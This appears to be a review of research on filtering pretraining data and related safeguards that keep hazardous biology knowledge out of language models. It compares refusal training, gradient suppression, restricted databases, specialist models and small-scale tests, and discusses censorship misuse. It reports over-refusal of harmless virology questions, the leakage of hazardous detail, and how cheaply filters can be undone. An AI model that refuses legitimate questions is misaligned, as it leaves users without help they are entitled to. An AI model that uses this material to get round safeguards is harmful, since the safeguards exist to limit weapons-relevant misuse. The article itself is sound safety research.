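The researchers also removed the answer options and had the models write their own answers. After token inoculation, the model refused 88% of the hazardous questions, but also 30% of the virology questions. The original model answered 57 of the virology questions correctly, the inoculated model 49, and the model with refusal training alone 36. The inoculated model lost fewer correct answers than one might expect from its refusal rate because the original model got most of these questions wrong. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the difference between 57 and 49 could be partly chance.

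Lee and colleagues argue that a model refuses more selectively when it has learned the answers it must withhold. They tested this by varying the share of correct answers in the marked fine-tuning examples from 30% to 100%. Across 24 runs, models that kept more hazardous knowledge refused more selectively (rank correlation 0.54), which is some evidence for the claim. But the experiment changed the fine-tuning answers and not the pretraining data, so it doesn't show that a model pretrained on filtered data would be harder to control.

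The main drawback is that the hazardous knowledge stays in the model's weights. The researchers designed the method for models available only through a provider, and acknowledge that an open-weight release would need other defences. Even without access to the weights, a user may get some hazardous information. Judges found usable hazardous detail in 6.9% of the inoculated model's written answers to WMDP-Bio questions, down from 45.0% for the original model.

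The result also depends on where the developer draws the boundary. If the developer marks too many sentences, the model also refuses harmless biology questions, and if too few, it answers more hazardous ones. The scoring method relies on keywords, so it can misjudge a sentence's purpose. Changing the boundary requires marking the text and training the model again, but this takes much less compute than repeating pretraining with a new filter.

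### Suppressing a subject on top of a filter

Glarou and Jaggi use some of the removed documents to train the model against the target domain during pretraining. They call the method DETER. It starts with a document filter that removes the most medical 20% of tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the remaining text, the model takes one step on documents from the most medical 5%. In its simplest form, this step is

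θ ← θ + c × η × ∇ℓ(θ)

where θ is the model's parameters, ℓ is its loss on the medical text, η is the learning rate and c sets the strength of suppression. Ordinary training subtracts the gradient ∇ℓ to lower the loss. Adding it raises the loss, so the model gets worse at predicting medical text.

The table shows the change in loss relative to an unfiltered model of the same size. General loss is the loss on educational web text, and biology loss is the loss on the correct answers to exam questions.

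| Parameters | General: filter alone | General: with suppression | Biology: filter alone | Biology: with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | −0.03 | +0.02 | +0.49 | +1.01 |
| 224 million | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.30 | +0.73 |
| 521 million | −0.02 | +0.04 | +0.40 | +0.70 |
| 1.03 billion | −0.02 | +0.01 | +0.44 | +0.59 |

Suppression had a small effect on general loss at every model size, but it always harmed biology more than the filter alone did. In return, it damaged medical knowledge about three times as much as the filter did. The extra harm to biology shrank as models grew, from 0.52 in the smallest to 0.15 in the largest. However, the largest model received weaker suppression (c = 3 instead of 5), so its low figures may not be an effect of scale.

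Suppression compares more favourably with token-level filtering. In the largest model, suppression removed more medical knowledge, raising medical loss by 4.09 compared with 3.04 for token-level filtering. It also kept more biology knowledge, raising biology loss by 0.59 compared with 1.01. In the two smallest models, however, suppression harmed biology more than token-level filtering did.

The main benefit is durability. The largest suppressed model needed 20 times as much medical text as the filtered one to match the unfiltered model's medical loss, though that was only about 2 million tokens, or 0.01% of the pretraining text. A developer who mainly wants to preserve biology knowledge would do better with the document filter alone.

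Suppression can also do serious harm that doesn't show up in a general test. Training software keeps running averages of past updates to help set the next one. When Glarou and Jaggi shared these averages between ordinary training and suppression in a model with 113 million parameters, loss on biology abstracts rose by 25.60, compared with 0.57 when they kept the averages separate. Sharing the averages made the model almost useless for biology, but general loss was almost identical in the two cases.

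Classifier errors also matter more than in ordinary filtering, because the model may be trained against harmless documents as well as not learning from them. The researchers reduced this risk by using a stricter threshold to choose documents for suppression. At that threshold, the classifier had a precision of 94% on their test set but found only about half of the medical documents. The method adds about 2% to the computation and between a third and a half to the memory needed for the model and its training state. Each model comes from a single pretraining run, and all are much smaller than the strongest models in use.

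### Supplying the missing facts

A filtered model can use a fact it didn't learn in pretraining if the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. The researchers suggest that a provider could connect a filtered model to a database of dual-use knowledge and open the database only to trusted users. A vaccine researcher could then get answers based on virology papers, while the public would use the same model without them.

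This would avoid training a second model, and the provider could update the database or withdraw a user's access at any time. But it would conflict with some other safeguards. Circuit breaking, for example, made the filtered models much worse at using the supplied abstracts, so a provider that wanted trusted users to benefit from the database would probably have to offer them a version of the model without circuit breaking.

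The test is also weak evidence about expert work. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write questions that a non-expert would find trivial with the abstract at hand, so a good score shows that the filtered models can find an answer in a short passage. A specialist may need a model to combine findings from many papers or notice a flaw in an experimental plan. Someone also has to know which document to look up, and a model without the background knowledge may not recognise what is missing. Nobody appears to have compared a filtered model that has a database with an unfiltered model on this kind of work.

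### A separate model for specialists

A provider could instead keep two models, a filtered one for the public and one with the full knowledge for vetted specialists. The simplest way is to copy the filtered model and continue training the copy on the removed text. In the Wikipedia experiment, fine-tuning brought the weakly filtered model's biology loss down to the unfiltered model's level in about 3% as many steps as the original training run, so making the second model could take much less compute than training the first. But a matching loss on encyclopaedia articles doesn't guarantee equal skill in research. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that a model may learn facts less effectively after pretraining than during it.

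They suggest getting both models from a single run of selective gradient masking instead. Specialists would use the version with the reserved parameters intact, and everyone else would use the version with them deleted. The standard settings don't suit this, because under them the model learned biology so inefficiently that it had an 85% compute penalty on the subject even before deletion.

The researchers got a more useful specialist model by reserving more parameters and letting biology articles also update some of the shared ones. Before deletion, the penalty fell to 30% on biology and was only 3% on adjacent subjects. But the deletion was less thorough. The biology penalty afterwards was 88%, so the public model did as well on biology as an unfiltered model trained with 12% of the compute. The equivalent figure for the weak filter was 5%. A provider would have to decide whether a better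 specialist model justified leaving more of the target knowledge in the public one.

Both arrangements help only people the provider approves. A student or a doctor at a small hospital may have good reasons to ask about virology but no easy way to prove them, so they would still get only the filtered model. The provider also has to protect the specialist model's weights from theft, since they contain the knowledge that filtering was supposed to keep out.

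If a filtered model's weights are public, no provider can check who is using it, so neither a restricted database nor a separate specialist model can limit access to hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues therefore describe a filtered model's ability to use supplied information as a limitation for open-weight models and a potentially useful property for closed ones.

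## How could a developer estimate the trade-off before a full training run?

A developer can estimate the trade-off by training small models on filtered and unfiltered data, then measuring how much harmless knowledge each filter removes for a given loss in the target domain. Small models make many comparisons practical, but they can miss damage to abilities that only larger models have. Nobody appears to have published the whole procedure for a truly hazardous subject.

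### The steps and who has tried them

1. Write down what the target domain includes and excludes.
2. Choose tests for the target, adjacent and general domains, with at least one adjacent test at expert level.
3. Train small models at several filter thresholds. For comparison, train one model on unfiltered data and one on data with the same amount of text removed at random.
4. Plot each model's loss on the target domain against its loss on the adjacent domain.
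5. Repeat this at several model sizes.
6. Give the filtered and unfiltered models the post-training planned for the full model.
7. Compare the models' knowledge, refusals and general ability, and choose a filter or decide against filtering.

Existing studies cover different parts of this question. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026) tests several filters at several model sizes, though its models learn from protein sequences instead of text.

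| Study | Filters compared | Filtered model sizes (parameters) | Adjacent test | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | Many thresholds, at one size | 61 million to 1.8 billion | Biology | Chat and refusal training, largest size only |
| Shilov and colleagues, Wikipedia | Two | 254 million | Medicine, chemistry, environment | None |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Several | 6.9 billion | School and college biology | No chat or refusal training |
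| Protein-model study | Four | 8 million to 3 billion | Viruses outside the filter | Training on laboratory measurements, largest size only |

Rathi and Radford came closest to the full procedure, using medicine as a proxy. However, they varied the threshold at 521 million parameters and gave chat and refusal training only to their largest models, so their results don't show how the threshold affects refusals.

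The small runs take little compute compared with a large one. Beam, an open-weight model from the company Reflection, uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

A developer could train models with 113 million, 224 million, 521 million and 1.8 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, using six versions of the data and three runs for each combination of model size and data version. Those 72 runs would need about 0.2% as much compute as Beam's pretraining. Training three models like the ones O'Brien and colleagues trained would add about 2%.

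Large developers may already have a suitable routine. Before accepting a change to its low-level training code or moving to a new cluster, the Beam team trained a series of models of increasing size and checked that the change did not materially affect the loss. A developer could test a filter the same way, as long as it measures the loss separately for each domain.

### Setting the boundary and choosing the tests

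Testing several boundaries for the target shows how much each extension adds. The protein researchers defined six nested boundaries, from influenza A alone to all viral proteins plus their close relatives, and used four of them as filters. In models with 650 million parameters, the widest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest (4.8% of the data against 0.11%) but raised the loss on viral proteins by only 1.6 times as much (0.161 against 0.102).

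The adjacent tests should include work that specialists do. The Beam report describes one candidate, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, whose 200 questions cover routine laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. PhD-level specialists wrote and reviewed the questions. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects all the correct ones and no others.

Guessing would rarely succeed on such a test, because four statements allow 15 combinations with at least one selected, and ten allow 1,023. Scores therefore have more room to fall than on a test with four options and one right answer. But a small model might score close to zero even without filtering, so this test suits the later, larger runs. Beam scored 48.5%, and SecureBio, which published the reference score, reports that 33% beats the median expert.

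A 200-question test is too small to detect a modest loss, because a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. An 80% chance of detecting a three-point drop at the usual 5% significance level would take about 4,400 questions if the two models' errors were independent. If the models answered the same questions and disagreed on only a fifth of them, about 1,700 would be enough.

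Loss is a more sensitive measure because every token in a test document contributes to it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* relies mainly on loss because common question-answering tests gave less smooth results.

A developer should also decide how large a drop in performance it could accept. Otherwise, it may treat a test too small to detect a drop as evidence that there was none. The protein researchers used an equivalence test, which checks whether a change is small enough to ignore. On 3,000 non-viral sequences, they ruled out a change in loss of more than 0.02 in either direction. They trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so this result covers those particular models and doesn't account for chance variation between training runs.

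### Reading the plot

A developer can plot target loss against adjacent loss, with one point for each threshold and one curve for each type of filter. They can then decide how high the target loss must be and choose the filter with the lowest adjacent loss at that level. Rathi and Radford compared document and token filters this way.

Glarou and Jaggi summarise the same trade-off as a ratio:

ratio = increase in loss on biology papers / increase in loss on medical papers

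A lower ratio of adjacent loss increase to target loss increase is better, but the ratio doesn't show how much the filter affected the target. Suppose one filter raises target loss by 0.1 and adjacent loss by 0.02, and another raises them by 1.5 and 0.45. The first has the better ratio (0.2 against 0.3), although it has hardly affected the target.

### Comparing models after the same post-training

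Post-training can narrow the gap between two models, widen it or change how a developer should interpret it. The protein researchers fine-tuned a filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements from non-viral proteins. They scored it by how well its ranking of mutations matched laboratory results, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Its score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model as it was before fine-tuning.

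That figure overstates the repair, because the same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model. The gap between the two models was about 0.116 before fine-tuning and 0.091 after both were fine-tuned, so it closed by only about a fifth.

The developer should also finish post-training before judging its side effects. During one stage of reinforcement learning, a version of Beam trained for safety became 10.5% less likely, in relative terms, to comply with harmless requests. The next stage, which combined it with a more capable version, raised compliance by 9.9%. An evaluation between the two stages would have overstated the final drop in compliance.

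At this point, a developer needs to count refusals separately, because the molecular biology test marks them as wrong answers. For another test, World-Class Biology, the Beam team also reports how often the model refuses and how accurate it is when it answers. With both numbers, a developer can tell whether to address a drop in score with better data or with different refusal training.

### Weighting losses by use

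A developer might want to combine the losses into one number, weighting each by how often people use the model for that kind of subject. The following calculation illustrates this with invented shares of use. Shilov and colleagues published the compute penalties for their Wikipedia experiment but did not combine them this way.

The weak filter (biology articles only) had penalties of 95% on biology and 7% on adjacent subjects, and the strict filter (adjacent articles too) had penalties of 96% and 67%. If the change in general knowledge counts as zero, then

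average penalty = adjacent share × adjacent penalty + target share × target penalty

For a general chatbot with 8% of its use in adjacent subjects and 2% in biology, the weak filter's usage-weighted loss is 0.08 × 7% + 0.02 × 95% ≈ 2.5%. The table also covers the strict filter and a second product that scientists use more heavily.

| Share of use | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| 8% adjacent, 2% target | 2.5% | 7.3% |
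| 40% adjacent, 10% target | 12.3% | 36.4% |

By this measure, the loss from the same filter is therefore five times as large for the second product as for the first. A developer with few scientific users might accept the strict filter, while one that sells to laboratories probably would not.

The calculation counts the penalty on general knowledge as zero because both filtered models gained general knowledge from the text that replaced the removed articles. If it included those gains, the average penalty for the first product would be about −6.5% with the weak filter and −6.2% with the strict one. Both filters would then seem to improve the model by almost the same amount, although the strict filter does far more harm to its knowledge of medicine and chemistry.

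Most of the weak filter's 2.5% loss is the intended loss of biology. A developer measuring only the collateral loss would exclude biology, which gives 0.6% for the weak filter and 5.4% for the strict one. The strict filter's loss is then about ten times the weak filter's, instead of three times.

The average also depends on the method of averaging. Loss falls roughly in proportion to a small power of compute, so it's just as reasonable to average the logarithm of equivalent compute:

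average penalty = 1 − (1 − adjacent penalty)^(adjacent share) × (1 − target penalty)^(target share)

For the first product, this gives 6.4% for the weak filter and 14.2% for the strict one. The ranking is the same, but the weak filter's figure is more than double what it was before. Neither average shows how the loss varies between users. A chemist who uses the model all day experiences the full loss in chemistry, even if other users mostly ask about films.

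The benefit of filtering is even harder to measure on this scale. Filtering is meant to reduce misuse, which depends on how many people would attempt something harmful, how much the model would help them and how much damage they would do. A change in loss measures none of these. The protein researchers point out that no benchmark yet connects their measures to biological risk for this type of model.

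The dollar cost of undoing a filter doesn't measure the filter's benefit either. The protein researchers could restore their largest filtered model's performance on viral proteins for less than $80 of computing time, but that figure leaves out the work of finding suitable data and doesn't show how many attackers the filter would deter. Someone has to decide on other grounds how weak the model must be in the target domain. The average can then help compare the filters that meet that standard.

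### Do small runs predict large ones?

The protein study suggests that small runs can show the direction of a filter's effects but may miss some effects entirely. The researchers trained models to predict hidden amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. The models had 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters, and each trained on about 315 billion tokens.

Filtering raised the loss on viral proteins at every model size, and the effect grew with each increase in size. The loss on non-viral proteins stayed within 0.008 of the unfiltered model's. Results from small models therefore predicted the direction of the effect on viral proteins but underestimated how large it would be in bigger models.

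By contrast, filtering significantly reduced the ability to predict the effects of mutations in viral proteins only in the two largest models, by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and 0.124 at 3 billion. A developer who stopped at 150 million parameters would have found no clear effect. Small-scale tests could also miss the loss of a harmless ability, such as interpreting an unexpected laboratory result, because a small model would fail at it with or without filtering.

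The average also hid large differences between virus families. Among families with at least 20 test sequences, retroviruses, which include HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the increase in loss in the 3-billion-parameter model trained without viral proteins. Mutation scores fell by 0.342 for retroviruses but only 0.018 for the influenza family. The unfiltered models performed best on retroviruses, so performance there could drop further.

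In the 650-million-parameter protein models, removing only some viral families mostly affected those families and did little harm to neighbouring ones. In the Wikipedia experiment, by contrast, removing biology also made the model worse at medicine and chemistry. One possible reason is that a model needs sequences from a viral family to learn that family well, whereas articles about medicine constantly rely on facts from biology. The protein results are therefore poor evidence that a narrow text filter would leave nearby subjects unharmed.

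Training length matters as well as model size. In the two largest models, the gap in performance on viral proteins between filtered and unfiltered training was still growing when training ended. These runs had 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original models of this type, so the researchers expect longer training to widen the gap. A short test run may underestimate both the intended loss of capability and the collateral loss.

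Rathi and Radford also found that filtering had more effect in larger models. But as their models grew, restoring the lost performance took a smaller fraction of the pretraining tokens, whereas in the protein models it took a larger fraction, measured by loss. The protein researchers trained every model size on the same amount of data, which may explain part of the difference. Glarou and Jaggi warn that their trends may not hold for hazardous subjects or larger models.

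The side effects of post-training can also change with model size. In an early version of Beam's safety training, the team scaled the model from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters without changing the data or method. The rate of unnecessary refusals fell by a relative 48.7%, while performance on harmful requests got slightly worse. If the same applies to filtered models, a small one may refuse far more harmless questions than the full-size model would.

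A developer can test its predictions by fitting the trend to its smaller models, predicting the result for the largest test model within its budget, and then training that model. A poor prediction would be a reason not to extend the trend to a model a hundred times larger, and even an accurate one would justify only a little more confidence, because new abilities may still appear beyond the tested range.

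### Text that only larger models can use

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found that larger models eventually gained from web text that small ones could not use, which is another reason to doubt small runs. Its filters selected for English, removed repetitive pages or tried to keep well-written ones, and none was a safety filter. The five filtered versions kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the text.

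The benefit of unfiltered text depended on the model's size relative to the corpus and on how long it trained. For a model with 1 billion parameters, unfiltered text began to outperform text from one of the standard filters after about one pass through a corpus of 670 million tokens. This took roughly three passes with 2 billion tokens and about ten with 10 billion. For a model with 80 million parameters, unfiltered text never outperformed the filtered text on the largest corpus.

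The researchers used this pattern to estimate how much compute would make it better to train on an entire 240-trillion-token web archive without that filter. Two extrapolation methods both gave about 10³⁰ operations, roughly 2,000 times the largest pretraining run in the estimates the researchers cite. They tested corpora of up to 10 billion tokens, so this is a very long extrapolation. They expect filtering to remain important when compute is limited.

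The models could learn even from documents with the words in random order. When the researchers added such documents to the original corpus, models with 330 million parameters eventually did better than those trained on the corpus alone, except when the shuffled text was eight times the size of the corpus. The researchers expected that mixture to catch up with more training. They suggest that a model can still learn from a shuffled sentence about Paris and France that the two words are connected.

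The experiments measured loss on general text and did not test hazardous or adjacent knowledge. So they don't show whether a larger model would gain more from the harmless text that remains after safety filtering or from the hazardous fragments that the filter missed.

When a filter seems harmless to performance in small models but lowers it in larger ones, the random-removal model in step 3 can help explain why. If random removal also lowers performance more as the models grow, the larger models probably just need more text. If only the safety filter's effect grows, the removed documents probably contained something valuable that the other documents lack.

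### When text is scarce

Developers with limited text have to account for repetition. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* cites earlier work in which repeating text gave diminishing returns after about four passes. Suppose a developer has 100 billion tokens in a specialist field and plans to train for 400 billion. Without filtering, training makes four passes through the text. A filter that removes 9% of the text raises this to 4.4 passes, and one that removes 40% raises it to 6.7.

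Small test runs would miss this cost if they never repeated text. The developer can avoid this by shrinking the corpus along with the model, so that the test repeats text as often as the full run would. The Bitter Lesson paper did something similar by taking random samples of the web archive and filtering each one.

Shrinking the corpus creates a different problem for rare facts. If 100 documents contain a fact, a 1% sample will contain about one. Removing that document removes the fact from the sample, even if dozens of copies would survive in the full corpus. The test can therefore overstate the loss of specialised knowledge, while the model's small size may hide it. To separate these effects, the developer could count how many documents in the full corpus mention a set of specialist facts before and after filtering, which doesn't require training a model.

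The largest developers can also run short of training data. One heavily filtered public dataset keeps about 1% of the web archive, or 3.8 trillion tokens. A trillion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would need 20 trillion tokens. Quality filters cause most of that shortage. A safety filter that removes a few per cent of the remaining text adds little to it, unless most of the removed text is scientific writing that the developer can't replace.

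### What developers disclose about their own filters

Many developers say they filter pretraining data, but few report what their models lose as a result. Shilov and colleagues list OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google among the developers that filter. The documents they cite include the model card for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, an Anthropic system card for two Claude 4 models and Google's technical report on Gemma 3. Rathi and Radford write that most frontier developers use basic filtering as part of their safety work. Neither group reports a measured loss of harmless knowledge for any of these models.

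Developers tend to describe their filters in general terms. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), a paper on how alignment methods could serve censorship, draws on Meta's Llama 3 report to list common practices: removing duplicates, personal information, and websites with unsafe, adult or low-quality content. An outsider can't tell from such a list how much medical or scientific text the filters also removed.

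The recent Beam report, for example, gives no threshold for its filters against sexual content and personal data, no share of text removed and no comparison with an unfiltered model. The team says future filtering will include detection "for individual harms". The report does include detailed biology results, and Beam ranked eighth of 13 open models on the molecular biology test. Those results can't show how much capability Beam lost to filtering, because the other models differ from it in size, data and training.

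Anthropic has published a controlled comparison, the experiment by Chen and colleagues on filtering weapons-related text. The experiment used a research model and did not measure losses from filtering in a released version of Claude. A developer could use small models to run the same kind of comparison for its own filter, and publish the results without revealing the full contents of its training data.

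Developers of biological models have been more specific. The protein study reports that the team behind Evo 2, a model of genomes, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins and found that mutation predictions became substantially worse for viral proteins but changed little for others. Public databases label viral sequences, so this kind of filter is much easier to describe and check than one for web text.

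### Removing politically unwanted knowledge

A government or company could use the same filters to suppress knowledge it dislikes. A keyword filter can remove references to a particular event, and a trained classifier can remove a viewpoint that has no fixed vocabulary. Ball and Hackemann argue that researchers who improve alignment methods are also improving tools for censorship. They want researchers to plan for deliberate misuse, not to stop alignment research.

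As evidence, they cite a 2024 *Financial Times* article about Chinese AI companies, which reportedly filter out problematic information and compile keywords that violate "core socialist values". They also cite research showing that Chinese chatbots refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. The refusals alone don't show that filtering removed the knowledge, because China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline.

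Suppression can also spread to models whose developers never intended it. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models gave censored answers when users wrote in Simplified Chinese. They attribute this to the Chinese government's influence on the text available in that language.

The estimation procedure would not count removing the targeted knowledge as a harm. Suppose a filter removed every account of one massacre and nothing else. Loss on text about the massacre would rise sharply, while loss on other history and on general subjects would hardly change, so the filter would look excellent on the plot. Greater precision reduces collateral loss for a censor just as it does for a developer removing weapons knowledge, and exam scores would barely change in either case.

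A censor has easier methods than filtering. Ball and Hackemann rate filtering as requiring very high computing resources and access to the pretraining process, while controls applied when people use the model need few resources and are easy to change. But filtering is more thorough, because a clever prompt can't extract an account of an event if the model never learned it. A user would have to supply the missing information or retrain the model, and someone who has never heard of the event would not know to do either.

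Outsiders can detect this kind of misuse only if they can examine what a filter removes. O'Brien and colleagues published a random sample of their removed documents, which revealed mistakes such as the basketball article. But a random sample could easily miss a rare political subject, and publishing the complete list would point attackers to the hazardous documents. A developer could instead let independent auditors search the removed text for historical events, political parties and named critics of the company or government involved.
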